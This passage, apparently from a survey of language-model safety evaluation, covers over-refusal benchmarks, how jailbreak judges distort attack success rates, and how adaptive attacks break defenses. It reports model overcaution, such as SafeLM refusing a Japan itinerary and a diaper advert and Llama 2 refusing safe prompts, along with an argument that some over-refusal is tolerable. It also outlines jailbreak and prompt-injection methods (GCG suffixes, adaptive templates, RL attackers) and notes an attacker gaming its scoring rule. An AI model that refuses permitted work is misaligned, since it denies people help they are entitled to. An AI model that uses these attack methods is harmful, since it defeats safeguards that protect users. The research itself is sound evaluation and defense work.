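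The best-known test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, such as questions about where to buy a can of coke, how to kill time at an airport or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe prompts help identify models that pass on the safe prompts by answering everything.

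Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on safe prompts. With its original system prompt, the model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used violent or criminal words in a safe context, such as a video game. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts and partly refused 15.6%. The researchers think the model had learned to react to particular words, perhaps because "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during its safety training.

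Their results also include a case where a model refused more and got better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe prompts and 0.8% of the safe ones. With a safety-focused system prompt, it refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts and 9.6% of the safe ones, and d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. A rise in refusals of harmless requests is therefore not enough to dismiss a safety gain, and has to be weighed against the change in refusals of unsafe requests.

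*OR-Bench* (2024) covers far more requests. It has 80,000 prompts designed to expose over-refusal, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts that serve the same purpose as XSTest's unsafe ones. *OR-Bench* tests 32 models from eight families and warns that refusal is "a false binary", since a model can also respond safely without refusing.

A model with a near-perfect XSTest score may still refuse harmless requests that look strange. Every XSTest prompt is a single, simple English question without a long role-play introduction or nonsense suffix. If a model refuses none of the 250 safe prompts, its true refusal rate is probably below about 1.2%, but only for prompts like those. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that passing their test doesn't establish a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness. Kumar and colleagues' curriculum study checked over-refusal only with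 XSTest, so its near-zero rates don't rule out refusals triggered by the suffixes in its attacks.

The form of a harmless request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. Even before any extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts and 22.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. XSTest may also have become too easy for recent models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public benchmarks, including XSTest, to six commercial models, and describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, so they can show little difference between models.

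### Two accounts of SafeLM

The choice of harmless requests may also explain why two groups reached different conclusions about SafeLM, the public model whose pretraining data included rewritten harmful text and refusals. Its developers, Maini and colleagues, tested their models on 300 harmless requests about controversial or harmful-sounding topics from the PHTest benchmark. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. The researchers concluded that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal, although they mention in their introduction that it modestly reduced helpfulness.

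Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own self-checking models and found that SafeLM refused ordinary requests. When one user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style without commas, SafeLM replied that the style was not culturally appropriate for a trip to Japan. When another asked for an advertisement in JSON format for a more comfortable diaper, SafeLM declined to help advertise anything, especially products for children.

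Both requests have harmless subjects but an unusual form, while PHTest concentrates on subjects that sound harmful. A model could therefore do well on PHTest and still refuse a harmless request because it bans commas. But two examples picked out by another team can't establish that this happened, and the model may have refused the diaper request because it mentioned babies.

Li and colleagues also report that, on 300 general instructions, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, a measure of how often it avoided over-refusing. Their baseline with ordinary pretraining scored 93.7%, a difference of 15 requests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about form, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the baseline 27.4%. The researchers attribute the low IFEval score to severe over-refusal, but they don't report how many of the failures were refusals. SafeLM also had different instruction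 tuning from the baseline, which could have made it worse at following such instructions even when it didn't refuse.

### Refusing strange inputs on purpose

Developers might reasonably decide that refusing strange inputs is worth the lost helpfulness. Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is tolerable if it makes a model much safer, because an unnecessary refusal limits the model's usefulness but does no obvious harm. They suggest that it may be worth refusing dangerous-sounding questions about a television show or a novel, so that people can't get real instructions by presenting their request as fiction.

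The number of unnecessary refusals depends on how often harmless users send such inputs. If one harmless message in 100,000 contained something that looks like a GCG suffix, refusing all of them would cause ten unnecessary refusals per million harmless messages, which most developers would accept. Now suppose that 2% of harmless messages use role play. If the refusal rate for those rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, as it did for jailbreak-like prompts in the 8B experiment, users would get about 12,000 more unnecessary refusals per million harmless messages.

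A developer can estimate these shares from real traffic, but they vary between products. A coding assistant often receives random-looking text, such as error logs, encryption keys and compressed data, while a customer service bot may almost never receive any. Role play is rare in a tax program but central to a storytelling app. How much refusals hurt users also depends on whether they can easily reword a refused message, which is harder when they need help with the strange text itself.

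Refusing strange inputs works as a defense only while attacks look strange. GCG is not designed to produce readable text, but other automated methods are, and an attacker who knows that a model refuses gibberish can require the suffix to look natural. The low success rate of ordinary GCG would then be little evidence of how often the new attack succeeds. Even where the defense works, developers should describe it as input filtering, which a separate filter might do without making the model itself less helpful.

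### Harmless requests with suffixes

To find out whether a lower attack success rate (ASR) under GCG reflects only more refusal, researchers need to test harmless requests with the same kind of suffix. They would start with pairs of harmful and harmless requests that use similar words, as XSTest does. For each model, before and after training, they would run GCG on the harmful requests and also add the resulting suffixes to the harmless ones.

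These suffixes are imperfect controls because GCG optimizes them to make the model comply. Adding one to a harmless request might make the model more likely to answer, which would hide any tendency to refuse strange text. The researchers should also test random strings of the same length, which look just as odd but aren't optimized for compliance. Running GCG directly on the harmless requests would be less useful, because the model would probably comply with them anyway and the search could only make refusals rarer.

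The invented figures below show how the test could distinguish two models with the same attack success rate. For simplicity, every answer to a harmful request in this example is either harmful or a refusal.

| Measurement | Before training | After: recognizes harm better | After: refuses strange text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with suffixes, refused | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Plain harmless requests, refused | 3% | 3% | 3% |
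| Harmless requests with suffixes, refused | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| d′ for requests with suffixes | 1.39 | 2.25 | 0.59 |

In both cases the attack success rate falls from 60% to 20% and refusals of plain harmless requests stay at 3%, so the usual tests would give the two models identical results. Distinguishing them requires measuring how often each model refuses harmless requests with suffixes.

With real models, researchers would need to count useless answers separately from refusals. A suffix computed for a harmful request might make the model's answer to a harmless one off-topic or garbled. Counting such answers as refusals would overstate how often the model refuses because of strange text. The control needs little extra computation, since a team that has measured the ASR already has the suffixes and only has to generate and judge more answers.

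## How the judge changes the score

Researchers can count useless answers separately from refusals only if their judge can tell them apart. Many judges can't, and changing the judge can reverse a comparison. SafeLM, for example, scored better than an ordinary baseline under one scoring rule and worse under another.

### What each kind of judge counts

The simplest judge searches each answer for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned to label answers. The one released with HarmBench, built on Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behavior and an answer, then classifies whether the answer is an example of that behavior. A language-model judge is a general chat model given written grading instructions. With a graded rubric, such a model gives several scores instead of one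 verdict.

The table shows how three of these judges would treat five answers to a harmful request, assuming the yes/no judge and the rubric (StrongREJECT) made no mistakes.

| Answer | Refusal phrases | Yes/no judge | Rubric, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then writes nothing useful | Harmful | Safe | 0 |
| Agrees, then refuses | Harmful, if the rule checks only the opening | Safe | 0 |
| Incoherent text | Harmful | Safe | 0 |
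| Some real help, with important steps missing | Harmful | Depends on the instructions | About 0.5 |
| Apologizes, then helps fully | Safe | Harmful | 1 |

Even careful judges differ on whether partial help counts as a successful jailbreak. Of the six that Mu compared, JailbreakRadar counts indirect or incomplete content as a success if it is relevant and does more than repeat the prompt, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. Human labelers also need a rule for such cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large study of judge errors, they rated whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

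### Scoring useful help

An earlier paper had reported jailbreaking GPT-4 43% of the time simply by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed scoring an answer by how much it would help the attacker:

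score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A language model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. One weakness is that a very convincing answer with no specifics can score 0.5. Another is that a detailed but wrong answer can score 1 if the judge doesn't detect the errors.

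Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to requests disguised by 17 jailbreak methods. Compared with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. The rubric and the HarmBench classifier each overestimated it by 0.01, while OpenAI's moderation tool underestimated it by 0.16. Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric.

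One reason for the overestimates was that some jailbreaks made models willing to answer but less able to answer well. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with anything. Because Dolphin doesn't refuse, any fall in its score had to come from worse answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality the most.

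Later work measured this loss using questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. But the loss is much smaller in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%.

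GCG caused almost no loss in any model, so an evaluator can't assume that a successful GCG attack on a capable model will yield poor answers. This doesn't show that the suffix would have jailbroken these models, because a suffix that a model ignores also causes no loss. Most of the larger losses came from jailbreaks that hide the request in a code, which weaker models struggled to decode.

### One attack under different judges

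Cakar and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored every answer in three ways. The columns below give the share of answers without a listed refusal phrase, the share that the Llama Guard classifier labeled unsafe, and the share that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful. "Single" means suppressing the direction at one layer and position, and "All" means suppressing it everywhere. The last row shows results from editing the model's activations directly, without a suffix.

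| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

GCG raised the success rate by 37 points under the phrase rule but never succeeded under either classifier. It is unlikely that the classifiers were just missing harmful answers, since both flagged plenty in the last row, where the model's refusals had been disabled. The suffix probably led the model to write something that was neither a standard refusal nor harmful help. The phrase rule also counted 39% of answers as harmful with no attack, which should have been a warning that the rule was unreliable.

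The conclusion about refusal also depends on the judge. Suppressing refusal everywhere ("All") beats "Single" under the phrase rule and Llama Guard but not under HarmBench, where both rates are tiny. The evidence that "All" works better therefore comes mainly from the least reliable column. In a separate test on the smallest Gemma 3 model, a suffix search scored 100% under the phrase rule because the model had become incoherent, as Cakar and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

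Success rates still vary widely when a modern judge replaces the phrase list. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 19 judges to score the results of GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B. The success rate ranged from 0% to 95%, and the two judges that matched fixed text gave 0% and 93%. GPT-4 gave 88%, GPT-5 gave 56% and the HarmBench classifier gave 67%. Without human labels, we can't tell from these figures which judge was right. The same judges put the success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, between 49% and 51%, so how much the scores vary depends heavily on what kind of answers an attack produces.

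A stricter judge can also widen the measured difference between two attacks. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained a model to write GCG-like suffixes and compared it with an earlier version on Llama-2-7B-Chat, allowing 100 attempts per request. Under one judge, the earlier version had a success rate of 93% and the new one 96%. When an attack also had to count as successful under the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 81% and 90%, which increased the difference from 3 points to 9.

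### How often judges agree with people

Precision is the share of answers the judge flags as harmful that people also call harmful, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both on 596 answers that HarmBench's developers had collected from many attacks and models. Three people labelled each answer, and by majority label about 45% were harmful. The last column follows from the other two.

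| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A team that used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge could have reported an attack success rate of 8% for answers that people would have scored at 45%. But the three chat models were small and Gao did not tune their prompts, so larger models with better prompts may do well. The comparison also favors the HarmBench classifier, since the answers came from its validation set.

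Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly caught and added one sentence of refusal to the start. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. If safety training teaches a model to apologize before giving a harmful answer, a judge with this weakness could wrongly score the model as more resistant to attack. Two human checkers disagreed about five of 80 altered answers, and in two of those cases the added refusal had misled one of them.

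Mu found much better agreement when the judges were larger and their instructions more structured. One of the two test sets had 400 answers from five attacks, including GCG. Its three human labelers agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement). JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human label 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. However, the same researchers made JADES and this test set, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success.

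The second set contained 330 answers from eight attacks, none of them explicit refusals. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of them correctly. A judge that labeled every answer safe would have been correct 78% of the time, because only 73 of the answers were harmful. More than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as harmful were not.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* likewise reports that, of four judges, the HarmBench classifier agreed best with people. A smaller classifier was right 71.4% of the time in one setting, but its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.38.

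### Answers to optimized attacks

Developers often validate a judge on clear refusals and clear harmful answers, but a GCG suffix can produce an answer that is neither. The suffix may contain scraps of code or formatting instructions, and the model may respond to those. In one case from *AmpleGCG-Plus*, the request was for malicious software and the answer explained a fragment of code in the suffix. In another, the request was for a weapon and the answer listed unrelated words. The judge that had scored the older attack at 93% labeled both answers harmful. A judge that has rarely seen such answers may rely on the alarming words in the request or on the absence of a refusal.

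Safety training can cause the same difficulty, because a judge that worked well on the original model's answers may not work on broken text like the kind the models trained against probes produced.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels on four open models' answers under GCG, other attacks and plain requests. It then tested four specialized judges on 2,746 of those answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on Gemma-27B's. Averaging several judges didn't help much because they tended to make the same mistakes.

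These figures don't mean that judges are usually no better than a coin flip. The researchers labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals and kept the cases that had fooled at least one judge. That probably explains much of the gap between these results and Mu's. But the flagged answers are the ones that make up an attack success rate, and people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, since it also says that labels became rarer as harmfulness rose.)

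### When the attack searches for a judge's mistakes

Some attacks generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. For example, best-of-N jailbreaking used up to 10,000 attempts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 answers is 63%. A model that never gave harmful help would then still appear jailbroken on most requests.

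A search can also exploit these mistakes more directly. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, uses a judge's verdicts to choose its next suffix. It is meant to find more harmful answers, but it gets the same reward when the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. In the labelled data, people did not consistently find answers from later in the searches more harmful than earlier ones.

The usual correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because precision describes single answers, while the success rate counts requests. A request with five flagged answers is more likely to include a truly harmful one than a request with a single flagged answer. The correction also doesn't account for harmful answers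 that the judge missed.

False alarms of this kind can hide a real gain from safety training. If a search continues until the judge flags an answer, the measured success rate may be high both for a weak model that gives harmful help and for a strong one whose harmless answers are flagged by mistake. Missed harm can make safety training look more effective than it is, if the trained model's harmful answers are harder to recognize.

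### Two corrections for the same judge

The curriculum study by Kumar and colleagues shows how much a correction for judge errors can depend on its assumptions. The study used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout. By its verdicts, the average rate of harmful answers to plain requests was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence, the researchers' easy-to-hard training method. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each answer. They found 13 harmful answers among the 100 that the judge had called safe, and one safe answer among the 100 that it had called harmful. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their labels 93.0% of the time, more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (91.0%), Llama Guard 2 (84.5%) or Claude Sonnet 5 (82.0%).

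The judge clearly marked harmful answers as safe more often than it marked safe answers as harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that their improvement is therefore a conservative estimate, because standard DPO produced more harmful answers for the judge to miss. That conclusion depends on which of the judge's error rates stays the same across the two models.

One possibility is that each verdict is equally trustworthy for both models. Then 99% of the answers judged harmful are harmful, along with 13% of those judged safe. If r is the reported rate,

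true rate = 0.99r + 0.13(1 − r).

This gives 33.2% for standard DPO and 21.5% for Staged-Competence. The gap shrinks from 13.6 points to 11.7 because Staged-Competence has more answers judged safe, and therefore more harmful answers that the judge missed.

The other possibility is that the judge misses the same share of truly harmful answers from both models. In the sample it missed 13 of 112 harmful answers, or 11.6%, and wrongly flagged one of 88 safe ones, or 1.1%. If h is the true rate,

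r = 0.884h + 0.011(1 − h).

Solving for h gives 25.6% and 10.0%, so the gap grows to 15.6 points. This estimate also depends on the sample, which had equal numbers of answers judged safe and judged harmful. Reweighting the sample to match standard DPO, where the judge called 23.5% of answers harmful, raises the share of harm missed to about 30%.

| What stays the same for both models | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Gap |
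|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 points |
| How often each verdict is wrong | 33.2% | 21.5% | 11.7 points |
| Share of harmful answers missed (11.6%) | 25.6% | 10.0% | 15.6 points |
| Share of harmful answers missed, reweighted (30%) | 33.2% | 13.7% | 19.5 points |

The second assumption may seem more natural, since a judge's ability to spot harm shouldn't depend on how much harm there is. A third of the sample came from models with no safety training, whose answers are mostly harmful, so the 13% is probably too high for the trained models. But the judge's ability could still differ between the models if training changed the kind of harm they do. If a model stops giving obviously harmful help but still gives subtly harmful help, the judge will miss a larger share of its harm.

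The improvement would disappear if about 26% of the Staged-Competence answers judged safe were harmful, compared with 13% for standard DPO. That seems unlikely, but the paper doesn't break down the 13 harmful answers the judge missed by training method. The 13% also comes from only 100 answers judged safe, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. With several hundred human labels for each model, both rates could be measured instead of assumed.

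GPT-4o-mini also decided which answers in the training data counted as safe. If it mislabels some kinds of harmful answers as safe, the models could learn to give those answers, and the test would count them as safe too. Every training method used the same data, but these errors could raise the safety score more for a method that learns the data's preferences more strongly.

The human check is weaker evidence about the study's jailbreak results, because all 200 answers were responses to plain requests. The result for PAIR, the attack that rewrites requests, is especially uncertain. GPT-4o-mini scored each attempt, PAIR kept the prompt with the highest score, and GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the attack had succeeded. False alarms could therefore have raised the success rate for both training methods, which might partly explain why PAIR showed so little difference between them on Llama.

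## What adaptive attacks have shown

Even with an accurate judge, a team can overestimate its model's robustness if the attack it uses is badly matched to the model. Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem well before anyone ran GCG on a chatbot. They proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. Other researchers soon broke most of these defenses, usually by redesigning an attack around the defense.

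### Hidden gradients

The standard attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to change the pixels a little at a time, each time in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. A defense can stop such an attack by removing the adversarial examples, or by only making the gradient useless for finding them. For example, if a classifier rounds its inputs, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient then gives no direction for changing the pixels, but the misleading images still exist.

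In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. In some, the gradients were missing or wrong. In others, they varied randomly, or shrank or exploded over a long computation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defense's paper had set.

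One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. The classifier with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack.

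The original results contained a clue. Images computed on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack had lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can, so the direct attack should have done at least as well. This is one of five signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues list:

- A single step along the gradient works better than many steps.
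- An attack without access to the model's gradients beats one that has them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- The success rate stays the same when the attacker may change the image more.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.

In each case, the search fails at something it should be able to do. But a defense that shows none of the signs may still be hiding its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that a defense can also hide its gradients and still provide some real robustness.

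The signs need careful interpretation with language models, because GCG's gradient is only a rough guide on any model. Random search may beat GCG even if safety training hasn't hidden the gradient. But when it does, GCG's success rate is still a poor measure of robustness. Two earlier results show a similar problem: GCG did worse than AutoPrompt in *Accidental Vulnerability*, and worse than no suffix at all on the abliterated Llama 3.

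### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defense is finished, by someone who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the stated threat model. A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) center their guide to testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, on adaptive attacks. They argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings against older defenses. They recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones on each image. They also warn readers not to follow the checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defenses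 did not.

Some later papers skipped even the simple checks. In the original tests of Sabre, an image defense, the classifier was more accurate after 100 steps of a gradient attack than after one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that the tests included no adaptive attack, and shows that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defense.

Most researchers took the advice, and by 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed all 13 defenses they chose from leading conferences, using only well-known tools. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out what the new one required.

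One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make the classifier's output jump at tiny changes to the image, so that the gradient at any one point was useless. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, but they ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

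Random changes to the image defeated another defense, and its accuracy on handwritten digits dropped below 50% after a few thousand tries. The changes themselves had little effect. The defense used random numbers to score images, so its result for the same image varied between runs, and with enough tries it made a mistake. Chat models that sample their answers have the same weakness.

Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under their attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains robust in tests, but scales poorly to large models, does not generalize to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

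### Aligned models under adapted attacks

Llama 2's chat models were among the strongest apparent examples of incidental robustness. GCG often failed on them, and Meade and colleagues described preference-trained models of this kind as extremely hard to jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested whether this resistance would hold against attacks adapted to each model. It used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the model's answer the top score of 10.

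The basic attack combined a hand-written prompt template with a suffix found by random search, which needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The search could run for 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times. When this was not enough for a harder request, the search started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

| Model | Best earlier ASR | Template alone | Template and search | Fully adapted attack |
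|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 100% | not needed | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 28% | not given | 96% |
| GPT-4o | none | 0% | little better | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | none | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30% | 0% | not given | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 38% | 0% | not given | 100% |
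| R2D2 7B | 61% | 8% | not given | 100% |

The earlier rates for GPT-4 Turbo, R2D2 and the two larger Llama 2 models were measured on different requests, sometimes with different judges, so the increases for these models are approximate. The 92% for Llama 2 7B came from an attack that rewords requests persuasively and had ten attempts at each. With one attempt at each, it succeeded on 46%, less than the 54% for GCG.

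Earlier evaluations had mostly run published attacks unchanged, without rewriting the prompt around the suffix for the model under test, reusing successful suffixes as starting points, or changing approach when a model resisted. Adapting the attack made a large difference on R2D2, the *HarmBench* model adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on 6% of requests, and the new template with a full search reached 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular arrangement, a request followed by a suffix. A differently structured prompt, which included an example of a harmful answer, succeeded on 90% by itself and on 100% with random search. The same prompt was less effective on Llama 2, so a fixed set of attacks would have missed the weakness of at least one of these models.

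The use of GPT-4 as the judge probably doesn't explain the high success rates, because three other judges, one of them a simple rule that checks for certain phrases, also gave nearly perfect rates in almost all cases. The exception was Claude 2.1, where the attack reached 100% only with 100 restarts and the researchers found that GPT-4 had marked several harmless answers as harmful. They also acknowledge that an answer with the top score may not be useful to an attacker.

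These results show that ordinary alignment training had not made the models nearly impossible to jailbreak, but it may still have made it harder. Because every model ended at or near 100%, the final success rates can't show whether one took much more effort than another. The template alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo, while on Llama 2 7B it failed every time, and half of the searches failed too. Some of that difference comes from the attack, since the researchers had refined the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

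### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues did for language models roughly what Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers. For each of twelve defenses, they chose from four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient search:** a version of GCG, which they used against only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model without safety training proposed a prompt, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Its weights were then updated to favor what had worked. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
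- **Evolutionary search:** a language model rewrote the most promising prompts from a growing pool.
- **People:** more than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching use extra instructions to keep a model on the user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a defense trained into the model, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The search also got past three of four filters in over 90% of cases, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Data Sentinel, which sets a hidden test to catch tampering, reportedly missed almost no attacks in its inventors' tests, but the reinforcement learning attacker bypassed it every time.

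Ten of the twelve defenses, including all of these, are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimized safety prompt, and circuit breakers change the model's training. Attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. None of the twelve was ordinary alignment training, so the paper is better evidence about how robustness tests fail than about how well such training works.

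Nasr and colleagues object to GCG as a standard test because researchers usually run it with a small budget and without adapting it to the defense. They also consider gradient methods unreliable on text, because a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably, and they generally recommend attacks that rewrite the text directly. GCG can still succeed, as it did on 96% of requests against RPO.

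On a selected subset of the prompt injection tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The result compares one algorithm with the best efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That is less certain now that a language model can read about a defense and adapt to it, and AI agents can write new attack algorithms, as in *Claudini*. Nasr and colleagues still had to write a scoring rule for most of the defenses they attacked with reinforcement learning, and the attacker sometimes exploited the rule. Against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks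 by hand.

### Circuit breakers and JBShield

Circuit breakers, which train a model to divert its internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful, had already failed one re-evaluation by then. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested the method with several attacks, including one on the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. That attack can set these numbers to any values, including ones that match no real token.

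Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the low success rates because an attack with that much freedom should always succeed. They changed the evaluation by using a different optimizer, starting from meaningful text instead of a repeated letter, and judging 20 answers per request during the search.

| Evaluation | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
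|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| … and 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The last change also makes it easier for the attack to succeed, since one harmful answer out of 20 is enough. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers judged harmful and found one error, on a request that the model had clearly complied with in other answers. The attack also succeeded every time on ordinary Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models. It therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but not whether circuit breakers offer any protection against attacks made of real text. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with readable prompts, which is stronger evidence against the defense.

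*JBShield* (2025) describes a defense that computes two scores from a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt if both are high. The paper reports adaptive tests in which three attacks, modified to target these scores, all failed on Llama 3 8B.

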